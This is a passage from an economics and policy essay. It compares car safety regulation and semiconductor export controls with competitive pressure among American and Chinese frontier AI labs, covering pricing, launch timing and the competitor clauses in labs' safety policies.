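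On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three university students died. Xiaomi, a phone maker that had started selling cars a year earlier, released a timeline from the car's data. The assistance system was steering at 116 kilometers an hour as the car approached roadworks. It gave a warning, and the driver took over about a second later. Within a few seconds of the warning, the car struck the barrier at roughly 97 kilometers an hour. In October, another SU7 crashed and burned in Chengdu. Bystanders tried to open its doors but couldn't, and the driver died.

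These crashes do not prove that the price war made Chinese cars less safe. Without crash rates for cars using driver assistance and for similar cars without it, nobody can say whether the systems cause more deaths than they prevent. Competition also put automatic emergency braking into cheap cars sooner. Tesla sold a package called "Full Self-Driving" in the United States for years without a comparable price war there. Flush electric door handles, which Tesla helped make fashionable, are also common outside China.

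Rivalry is more clearly connected to the marketing and the pace of release. A maker that described its system modestly risked losing buyers to rivals that made bigger claims, and sending unfinished software to customers was a cheap way to test it. On April 16, 2025, 18 days after the Anhui crash, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in nearly 60 companies and told them to stop exaggerating what their systems could do and stop testing software on customers. Xiaomi and others soon replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving" in their advertising.

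### How long the rules took

Binding technical standards came more slowly.

| Subject | Main requirement | Issued | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | No fire or explosion for at least two hours after a cell overheats uncontrollably | March 2025 | July 2026 for new models, a year later for existing ones |
| Door handles | A mechanical release inside and outside | February 2026 | January 2027 for new models, 2029 for those already approved |
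| Assisted driving | Minimum functions, data recording, user training and tests | July 2026 | January 2027 |

Only the assisted-driving standard looks like a response to the Anhui crash. The ministry had been working on the battery standard well before that crash. The previous battery standard required only a five-minute warning before a fire reached the passengers. The ministry had also published a draft of the door-handle rule a few weeks before the Chengdu crash.

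The assisted-driving standard sets separate requirements for systems that keep a car in one lane, systems that handle several lanes and systems that follow a navigation route. Makers have to pass track tests, road tests and document checks (People's Daily, 2026). The ministry says the standard fills a gap in the safety baseline (Xinhua, *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*, 2026). By then 70 percent of new passenger cars in China had driver assistance, and more than 30 percent could follow a navigation route. A separate standard for fully automated driving followed in August (China Daily, *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems*, 2026).

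The government took 18 days to act on advertising, 15 months to issue a standard for assisted driving and 21 months to bring it into force. Regulation is catching up, but the technology had already reached most new cars. China could at least write the rules alone and apply them to every maker selling there, without waiting for the international agreements on vehicle safety that many other countries use. This also reduced the pressure to cut corners, because makers that tested more carefully no longer had to worry that their home rivals would skip the same tests.

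The standard took twenty-one months, about as long as a Chinese maker needs to develop a new car, so it arrived roughly one generation late. AI labs release new models every few months, so a rule that took as long would arrive several generations late.

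## Semiconductors: protected makers and makers cut off from suppliers

Market barriers protected China's carmakers from foreign rivals while they were learning, and they could still buy foreign parts and machinery. Its chipmakers have faced nearly the reverse. China imported foreign chips in large quantities for decades, and since 2019 Washington has used input controls to cut a growing number of Chinese firms off from the foreign tools, parts and software they need to make their own. These controls can also bring customers to other firms, because a Chinese factory that can't buy an American machine has to look for a Chinese one.

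### Learning by doing

A factory etches many chips at once on a silicon wafer, and its yield is the share of them that work. When a factory began making a new memory chip in the 1970s, often 95 percent of its output failed, according to Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*. Engineers got the temperature, timing, chemicals and dust under control largely by trial and error, so the yield rose and the cost of each working chip fell as the factory made more. Economists call this learning by doing. If X is a maker's total output so far, the usual formula is

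unit cost = c · X^(−b)

A 1983 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment put b at 0.28 for semiconductors, which means that each doubling of total output cuts unit cost by about 18 percent.

Suppose two equally good chipmakers each sell 100 million chips in Europe. If one also sells 100 million in a home market closed to the other, its unit cost ends up 18 percent lower and it can undercut its rival in Europe. It can also price low from the start, because it can count on the extra volume. A closed home market can therefore increase exports without any subsidy.

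Guaranteed sales at home give a maker a lasting advantage only if the knowledge it gains stays with it. Rivals could photograph a chip and copy its layout, and the basic techniques spread quickly across borders, but the details of production were specific to one firm and sometimes to one factory. The knowledge in AI models spreads more easily, through open weights and distillation, so guaranteed home sales probably give an AI lab a less lasting advantage than they gave memory chip makers.

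### Japan's 16K memory chip

The 16K memory chip, which sold mainly from 1978 to 1983, was the first chip that Japan exported on a large scale. American firms had 88 percent of their home market but only 13 percent of Japan's, although the chips were interchangeable and cheap to ship. In the rest of the world they had 72 percent. Japan had removed most formal barriers in 1975. American firms blamed the big Japanese electronics groups, which made chips and bought them from one another. They accused these groups of shutting out foreigners with quiet official encouragement. Baldwin and Krugman estimate that this had the same effect as a 26 percent tariff.

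Baldwin and Krugman's simulation had six identical American makers and three identical Japanese ones, all just breaking even. At equal output, the American makers' costs would have been about 6 percent lower. But each Japanese maker produced more, selling about 70 percent of its chips at home, so its cost for each additional chip was very slightly lower. Baldwin and Krugman then changed the barriers and let firms enter or leave.

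| | Japan closed, as it happened | Both markets open | Both markets closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American makers | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Japanese makers | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Price in the United States | $1.47 | $1.30 | $1.49 |
| Price in Japan | $1.47 | $1.37 | over $2 |

In the model, no Japanese firm enters when both markets are open. Without guaranteed home sales, a Japanese maker produces less, which raises its unit costs and cuts its sales further, until entry is unprofitable. Protection creates an export industry but leaves Japan about 5 percent worse off in this market, counting buyers' gains and makers' profits together, because Japanese buyers pay more and Japanese makers earn no extra profit to compensate. Baldwin and Krugman call the policy a "Pyrrhic victory." The United States loses about 10 percent.

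The last column comes closest to two separate national markets. It has twelve makers instead of seven, each with less experience and higher costs, and buyers in the smaller market pay far more. The earlier fixed-cost argument about AI training implies the same duplication.

Baldwin and Krugman call their work preliminary, with good reason. If the makers had competed as hard as standard theory assumes, only two could have broken even, so the model has to assume they competed less aggressively. If yields rose with time instead of output, a large home market would be less of an advantage. The model also takes the arrival of each new generation of chips as given, so it can show who wins a generation but not whether closed markets bring the next one sooner, which is the question that matters most for a race at the frontier.

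Japan's government also helped pay for joint research. From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba worked with MITI on very large scale integration (VLSI), which means packing many more components onto a chip. The government paid about 40 percent of the programme's cost of roughly 70 billion yen. The companies shared research on manufacturing methods but still competed on products.

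Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, thinks the American industry's sympathizers greatly exaggerate what MITI did. Japanese makers probably had easier access to capital through affiliated banks, which helped them survive slumps. American makers suffered from expensive credit, a strong dollar, slow adoption of new production methods and poor quality control. Irwin also doubts that market shares prove much, since American distributors also refused to carry Japanese chips. If these causes explain most of Japan's rise, the simulation overstates what a closed market can do.

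### The 1986 agreement

Between 1978 and 1986 the American share of the market for DRAM, the main type of memory chip, fell from 70 to 20 percent, and Japan's rose from under 30 to about 75. In the slump of 1985 every American firm that sold DRAM on the open market stopped doing so, except Texas Instruments and Micron. Washington threatened duties, and in 1986 Japan agreed to stop selling chips below what the United States considered a fair price. The Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter, and Japan's trade ministry, MITI, pressed the companies to cut output and exports. A secret side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years.

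The price floors mostly helped the firms they were meant to restrain. Irwin cites reports that Japanese makers earned $1.2 billion on one type of DRAM in 1988, money they could put into research. High prices also helped South Korean makers, whom the agreement did not cover, enter the market sooner. Texas Instruments and Micron did well, but the American firms that had left DRAM did not come back, and a plan for a joint American memory company collapsed. Computer makers, which had to buy the expensive chips, organized against the floors and got them dropped in 1991.

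Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that the price floors hurt American industry more than Japanese industry because they ignored the learning curve. A maker may sensibly sell its first chips below their current cost, because the experience it gains makes later chips cheaper to produce. The floors also did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory for less than their American competitors.

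Foreign firms reached 20.2 percent of the Japanese semiconductor market at the end of 1992. Irwin credits this to pressure from MITI and a greater American presence in Japan, but attributes the American industry's wider recovery to its move from memory into microprocessors and custom chips.

### Brazil's reserved computer market

Brazil protected its computer makers much more strictly. In 1977 its military government began reserving the market for small computers for Brazilian firms. The firms responded by copying American designs, first 8-bit machines, including Apple clones, and later the 16-bit IBM PC.

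Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, estimated how far Brazilian microcomputers lagged behind American ones. They took the prices of 513 Brazilian models from a São Paulo newspaper's lists between 1984 and 1992 and estimated how much each feature, such as memory or disk space, added to the price. They then compared the results with American estimates and found that a Brazilian machine cost 70 to 100 percent more than a similar computer in the United States. Brazil's price for a given performance in 1985 matched the American price in mid-1981, and the lag ranged from three to five years over the whole period. In the published version, Luzio and Greenstein (1995) estimated that buyers lost nearly 20 percent of what they spent on Brazilian microcomputers.

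Quality-adjusted prices fell by about 4.6 percent a quarter until 1990, so copying let Brazilian firms improve at roughly the foreign pace, but they never caught up. When Fernando Collor became president in 1990 on a promise to end the policy, prices began to fall by about 15 percent a quarter. Several makers went into steep decline, and many engineers lost their jobs.

The Brazilian makers produced too few computers to learn much. In 1986, their best year for output, they made about 183,000 microcomputers. Ten firms supplied around 80 percent of legal sales, or roughly 15,000 machines each, and did not make them for export. Smuggled computers took much of the rest of the market. Local-content rules also forced the computer makers to buy Brazilian components at two to five times world prices. Protecting the component makers thus restricted the computer makers' inputs, so the two protections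 worked against each other.

Beck, in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, takes a more favorable view. Brazil persuaded local banks and industrial groups to invest, built up technical skills and limited the influence of foreign computer companies for more than a decade. A government that mainly wants independence may count that as a success, and one seeking its own AI models could accept a lag of several years for the same reason.

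### American controls on Chinese firms

The US controls began with Huawei, which the Commerce Department put on its Entity List in May 2019. American firms need a license to supply foreign organizations on that list. TSMC of Taiwan could still make the chips Huawei designed until 2020, when Washington extended its rules to foreign factories that used American equipment. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, joined the list in December. In October 2022 Washington extended the controls beyond named firms, restricting sales of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them to buyers anywhere in China. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from selling China its most advanced machines, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of some other chipmaking machines.

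Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone business so that Honor could keep getting chips. In 2023 Huawei surprised US officials with a phone that ran on an advanced SMIC chip. Its revenue in 2024 was 862 billion yuan, still a little below the 2020 peak.

Other firms on the Entity List shrank too. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 listed firms with similar Chinese firms not on the list from 2012 to 2024. After listing, revenue was 58 percent lower on average than it would otherwise have been, total assets 36 percent lower and employment 33 percent lower. These effects grew with time, but the firms' solvency ratios did not change significantly, so the typical listed firm got smaller without going bankrupt.

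This evidence is biased towards survivors, because a firm had to report at least three years of figures after its listing to enter the sample. The 149 firms in the sample are also a small part of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list. A firm that moved its business to a new, unlisted affiliate would look smaller than it was, and Albertson and colleagues could not track such moves.

### Research, patents and state money

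A sanctioned firm can shrink and still do more research. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The government first proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review, so the study could compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

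Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90 percent, and from the whole world by 55 percent, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. Research spending at the affected firms rose by 49 percent and patent applications by 41 percent. The response came mainly from firms not owned by the state. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, which had gained customers who previously bought from American firms, responded even more strongly, and their patent applications in the restricted technologies rose by 361 percent.

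The 2007 rule covered many ordinary industrial products, and a passable substitute for one of those is much easier to make than the most advanced chip tools. Patent counts also measure activity, so a firm can file many patents and still be far behind. Still, Albertson and colleagues review several studies of the Entity List itself that also find firms filing more patents and spending a larger share of revenue on research after being listed. Other work they cite links the controls to financial distress and unstable cash flow.

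Sanctions can also steer public money. Albertson and colleagues cite research by Hu and co-authors, who found that a sanctions listing makes Chinese subsidies more effective by easing firms' access to finance. Another study they cite found that after 2014 the Russian government compensated sanctioned firms with subsidies, contracts and loans, and that their revenue and capital rose while unsanctioned firms found credit harder to get. Other promising Chinese companies could face the same difficulty if banks and ministries favor chipmakers.

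China's main chip investment fund predates the controls, however. Beijing raised about 139 billion yuan for it in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The last round was about as large as the first two combined, which fits the idea that American pressure led Beijing to spend more. But Beijing had wanted chip independence for years, and nobody can observe how much it would have spent without the controls.

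### The cost to American suppliers

American firms lost sales, including some that the law still allowed. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, found that suppliers affected by the controls stopped selling to Chinese customers. An earlier version of the study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, reports that they dropped even customers the controls did not target. It also reports that the suppliers' market value fell by $130 billion and that their profitability and employment declined. It found no sign that they moved their supply chains home or to friendly countries. CSIS, a Washington think tank, concludes in its memo *Collateral Damage* that these firms were not finding new buyers.

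American chip firms pay for research largely out of sales, so losing a market could slow the leader as well as the follower. This problem may grow, since the share of American exports subject to export controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper. The AI boom has hidden the effect at Nvidia, which took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 when Washington blocked a chip designed for China, while its total sales kept rising fast.

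A defender of the controls in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* replies that American firms' competitive position relative to foreign firms matters, not their lost revenue. The danger, in this view, is that other countries' suppliers will fill the gap, help China reach the frontier and then compete with American products everywhere. The argument therefore depends on allies joining the controls. Crosignani and colleagues found that the Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese and other non-American suppliers, the outcome the defender fears.

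### China's chip industry in late 2026

The hardest gap to close is in lithography, which uses light to project a circuit pattern onto the wafer. Shorter wavelengths draw finer patterns. Only ASML makes the best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. SMIC has to use the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and expose some layers several times, which adds steps and chances for error.

China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in July 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). ASML did so about two decades earlier. In October the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source, one component of an EUV machine, and said that 90 percent of its parts were Chinese. The source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source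 debuts at 15W*). The light sources in ASML's current production machines produce about 500 watts.

Experts interviewed in South Korea for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho, suspects that China's announcements of progress are partly meant to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. State-backed projects also have to show results to keep their funding. In December 2025, Reuters described a more serious effort, a secret prototype in Shenzhen that was built with the help of former ASML engineers. It generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

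Chipmakers keep their yields secret, and the public figures are old or weak. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 40 percent of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from 20 percent a year earlier. If the cost of a wafer stayed the same, that doubling halved the cost of each working chip, so SMIC was learning by doing on orders that might otherwise have gone to TSMC.

Huawei's Ascend chips lead the Chinese market. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports in *Глава Huawei* (2026) that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China. Washington limits what Nvidia may sell there and Beijing discourages purchases, so these sales are weak evidence of which chip buyers would otherwise choose. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026), an article on a small trade site, roughly estimates that the Ascend 910C runs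 language models at 60 to 70 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and does low-precision arithmetic at about a seventh of the speed of a much newer Nvidia chip.

Huawei has brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters to early 2027, and says that each 960 chip will be about twice as powerful as its predecessor (Открытые системы, *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов*, 2026). The company also admitted that it could not meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026), and more design effort does not fix a shortage of factory capacity.

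Memory has grown fastest. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, had revenue of 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, seven times as much as a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. CXMT attributed the growth to more capacity, better yields and high prices during a worldwide shortage, so its output has grown much less than its revenue.

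### Delay and mobilization

The gap between SMIC and TSMC is the clearest support for the view that export controls slow their target. SMIC started volume production of 14-nanometer chips about four years after TSMC reached the equivalent generation. The lag was three to four years at 7 nanometers and has passed five at 5 nanometers, since the SMIC process in Huawei's phones of late 2025 still fell short of what TSMC offered in 2020. SMIC made these chips largely with foreign machines, many of them bought before the rules tightened, so the lag could widen as those machines age.

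The case for mobilization is that the export controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers. Before 2019, Huawei bought from TSMC, and Chinese factories bought American, Dutch and Japanese tools, because those suppliers were better. Chinese toolmakers could not sell enough to improve with experience. The controls gave them a closed home market, which turned weak makers into exporters in Baldwin and Krugman's simulation, and foreign suppliers bore part of the cost. The controls also gave private firms a reason to cooperate with a state plan that many of them would once have ignored. Huawei's customers, SMIC and the toolmakers now need one another to succeed.

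Cutting a country off from foreign chip suppliers can hurt it immediately and still help its own makers improve over several years. The Brazilian case suggests that forcing buyers to use poor local inputs holds back everything built from them. Makers also need high production volume to improve. China has far more volume than Brazil had, but that may not be enough to master EUV, because a factory can't improve its yield on a machine it doesn't have. The controls therefore look most likely to backfire in older chips, memory and ordinary factory tools, and least likely to in the most advanced chips. For the AI race, that would mean several years of scarce computing for Chinese labs, followed by a supplier base that Washington can no longer cut off.

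To test whether mobilization or delay is the larger effect, researchers could repeat the 2007 comparison for the newer rules. They would match tools and chips just above a control threshold with similar ones just below it, and measure performance and working output instead of patents. Mobilization would outweigh delay if Chinese substitutes improved faster above the threshold and the lag behind TSMC began to shrink in volume production, not only in prototypes.

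Sales of Huawei's Ascend chips outside China would be better evidence than sales inside it that protection has produced a real competitor. If buyers in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia picked Ascend when they were free to buy Nvidia, that would be strong evidence, as Japan's exports once were. Washington's licenses for Nvidia's H200 offer another test. If Chinese firms quickly return to Nvidia whenever Beijing lets them, the controls have mostly been holding back demand for better chips, but if they stay with Huawei, the controls have helped create a rival.

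## Whom frontier AI labs race against

A barrier between two countries' AI markets slows their labs only if it removes the rivals they were trying to beat. OpenAI may be hurrying because of Google and Anthropic, because of Moonshot and DeepSeek, or because the US government wants an American company to lead. Launch dates, prices, company statements and safety policies offer some evidence about which pressure matters most, and this seems to depend on which decision a lab is making.

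### What each answer predicts

| | If home rivals matter most | If foreign rivals matter most | If governments matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release dates | Cluster around launches in the same country | Follow launches abroad | Follow official approvals and contracts |
| Spending | Grows with the contest for home customers | Jumps when a foreign lab closes the gap | Grows with public money, whatever the sales |
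| Prices | Fall even where foreign models are shut out | Fall after a cheap foreign model arrives | Change little |
| Safety commitments | Weaken when a home rival skips tests | Weaken when a foreign rival does | Depend on what the state demands |

These pressures can operate together, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. China offers the most direct test, because the leading American closed models have never been openly sold there. If a barrier reduces rivalry, we would expect Chinese labs to have used their protection to keep prices high and take their time.

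### Release dates in the United States

American labs often announce or release models on the same day. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, the day Anthropic introduced its first Claude model. On February 15, 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI announced its video generator, Sora. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models came out on August 5, 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out within minutes of each other on February 5, 2026.

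Some same-day launches would happen by chance. If three labs each made six notable launches a year on random working days, each pair would share a launch day about 0.14 times a year (6 × 6 / 250), and the three pairs would produce about 1.3 shared days in three years. There were at least four. But these four are well-known cases, not a full count, and labs avoid Fridays and holidays, which makes chance overlaps more likely.

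Shared launch dates are also weak evidence of racing, because a lab with a finished model can move its launch by a day to compete for headlines without cutting any tests. Better evidence comes from December 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 did well. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about a week and a half later but said it had been working on the model for months. Competition from a domestic rival therefore changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, but perhaps not when the next model was ready.

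### DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025

The clearest statement that a Chinese model changed an American lab's timing also comes from Altman. A week after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, he called it impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases." OpenAI had said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, and Altman had repeated that schedule three days before R1 appeared, so o3-mini's release on January 31 does not show that R1 sped it up.

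The terms of o3-mini's release changed more visibly than its date. Three days after R1 came out, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would also get o3-mini. In February, OpenAI began showing users more of the model's reasoning, which R1 already displayed in full.

Investors expected R1 to reduce spending because DeepSeek seemed to have done so much with so little, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. But within three weeks, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon had all announced larger capital budgets for 2025 than for 2024. They had probably planned these budgets before R1, so the announcements show only that a cheap rival didn't make them cut back. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) reports that the same doubts returned with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, and that analysts again expected demand for computing to keep rising.

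### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company said it came close to the performance of Anthropic's Fable, then among the strongest American models. K3 launched a month after the US government abruptly withdrew Fable and its sister model Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

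| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26 | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 in three sizes: Sol (the largest), Terra and Luna |
| July 17 | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| Late July | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5 |
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts Terra's price by 20 percent and Luna's by 80 percent |
| August 13 | Google launches Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price |
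| August 18 | OpenAI discloses that it paused some training for two weeks |
| August 21 | OpenAI cuts Sol's price by 20 percent for input and 33 percent for output, for three months |
| August | Anthropic cancels a 50 percent price rise for Claude Sonnet 5 due on September 1 |

Many commentators saw OpenAI's July price cuts as a response to K3. Caixin's *OpenAI宣布GPT-5.6部分模型最高降价80% 挑战国产模型价格生态位* (2026) described them as a challenge to Chinese models in their own price range. But Caixin's *OpenAI发布GPT-5.6 降价开启美国大模型价格战* (2026) had already reported in June, three weeks before K3 was released, that GPT-5.6 was opening an American price war. ifeng's *OpenAI大幅降低两款GPT-5.6模型价格* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, said the pressure came from Google, Microsoft and the Chinese startups, and from customers who had become more careful about costs.

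OpenAI gave a different reason, saying that GPT-5.6 had helped to optimize the systems that run its models and that it was passing the savings on to customers (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*). Lower costs alone are unlikely to explain the size of the cuts, because a firm without rivals has little reason to pass on all of its savings. In the textbook case of a monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve, the price falls by half as much as the cost. Luna's input price fell from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens, so in that case its cost would have had to fall by $1.60, which is more than the original price. Competition therefore probably contributed, but the calculation can't show whether it came from Chinese or American rivals. Google's Flash models, for example, compete for the same bulk work as Luna.

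Anthropic could not have trained Opus 5 in the days after K3 appeared, but it could have changed the price. According to *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (龚正, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Anthropic said it cancelled the price rise to give businesses stable costs. The article also reports the general view that American labs were responding both to cheap Chinese models and to one another.

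Two other events that summer suggest that a strong foreign rival, or a government worried about one, does not always make labs go faster. The company paused parts of its development after finding that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's own safety policy. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had done so over safety concerns. Washington had Anthropic's models withdrawn and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of trusted partners.

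An American ban on Chinese open-weight models would remove some of K3's pressure on prices in the United States, but not in third countries.

### What an event study would need

Economists often test for a response with an event study, which compares what happened just after an event with what would normally have happened. If three American labs each make a notable launch or price change every two months, they make about 18 a year in total, and a two-week period starting on a random date has about a 50 percent chance of containing at least one. An American announcement within two weeks of a Chinese launch is therefore weak evidence that the American lab was responding to it.

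A convincing study would need to cover many launches, including R1, K3 and comparable American ones, to see whether labs react more to domestic rivals than to equally strong foreign ones. It would have to measure outcomes that can change within the period it covers. A lab can change a price in a day and shorten its testing within a few weeks, but it decides on large training runs months in advance. The launches should also be unexpected, since a lab that expects a rival's model may respond before it appears.

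The study would also need a point of comparison. Luna, which competes most directly with cheap Chinese models, became 80 percent cheaper in July, while the price of Sol, the strongest version, stayed the same until late August. Pressure from cheap Chinese models should produce this pattern, but so would small models being easier to run efficiently. The best evidence would be internal schedules, written before the rival's launch, that list planned launch dates and testing periods, but labs rarely publish these.

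### Testing time and clauses about competitors

The evidence on testing is thinner but closer to racing as defined at the start. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, with some testers getting less than a week for the o3 model. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that reviews had become much shorter since GPT-4. The Financial Times's sources blamed competitive pressure, and the rivals the newspaper named were Meta, Google and xAI, all American. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both explanations may be partly right, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed.

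Days after that report, OpenAI published a new version of its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of its clause about competitors. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in an area such as biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

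The clause covers "another frontier AI model developer" and doesn't distinguish domestic from foreign rivals. In practice, a foreign lab may be more likely to trigger it, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so a High-capability open model could hardly have protection comparable to a closed model's. OpenAI could then easily meet the requirement to stay stricter than the other developer, which would leave the judgment about overall risk as the main constraint. Rivals also matter apart from the clause, because OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk already created by other companies' models whenever they decide whether safeguards are sufficient.

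Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction. It originally committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

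The current version contains two promises to delay models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay if it has to.

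"Competitor" also includes foreign labs here, even a Chinese lab that sells nothing in America. A single careless lab in either country, or one whose safety work outsiders can't check, is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. A market barrier might weaken the promise, because Anthropic is less likely to have strong evidence about labs it has little contact with. Google DeepMind also warned in its February 2025 safety framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field did the same.

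Companies wrote these rules for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025 and that most risk management is still voluntary. The clauses show that labs expect rivals' safety standards to affect their own, wherever those rivals are, but not that a particular rival has already led a lab to lower its safeguards.

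### Chinese labs without ChatGPT next door

By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered with China's internet regulator. Many were small or built on other firms' models, but at least seven companies are now serious competitors in general-purpose models: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). Drawing on 35 years in the technology business, Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that these labs compete with one another to survive far more than they coordinate against the United States.

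Chinese AI firms began a price war in May 2024, when DeepSeek offered a new model for 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens. Zhipu and ByteDance cut prices within days. On May 21 Alibaba cut the input price of one of its models by 97 percent, and a few hours later Baidu made two of its models free. Tencent followed the next day. These firms could not have been defending their home customers against ChatGPT, because China's filters already blocked it.

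When OpenAI announced the following month that it would cut off its remaining developers in China, Zhipu, Baidu and Alibaba quickly began competing for them by offering free tokens to those who switched.

Rivalry within China also helped spread open weights. After R1, Baidu announced that it would make its chatbot free and publish the weights of its next main model, although its chief executive, Robin Li, had long defended closed models. Graylin says the labs had commercial reasons for openness: Alibaba wanted cloud customers, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. Alibaba released a new model on the first day of the 2025 Lunar New Year holiday, when most of the country was off work. Before the 2026 holiday, Alibaba and Tencent promised users billions of yuan in giveaways through their chatbots.

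Investors seem to regard Chinese labs as threats to one another. On the day K3 came out, Zhipu's shares fell by 28 percent and MiniMax's by 16 percent, and Zhipu's fell another 20 percent the next trading day, according to TMTPost's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达*. Like launch dates, this evidence needs caution, because markets were falling generally that week. TMTPost's *Kimi K3 时刻* attributes that decline partly to a rate rise in South Korea and geopolitical tension. But Zhipu's fall of over 40 percent in two trading days is much too large for the general decline to explain easily.

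The pace has not slowed since. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October, three months after K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro overtook open models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek on an independent index. The DeepSeek model's name includes the date October 17, less than a week before Moonshot's announcement.

Investment has grown too. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. By August 2026 Alibaba was selling new shares to pay for more infrastructure, Tencent was selling part of its stake in the video company Kuaishou, and ByteDance's capital spending for the year was on track to reach as much as $70 billion, according to 龚.

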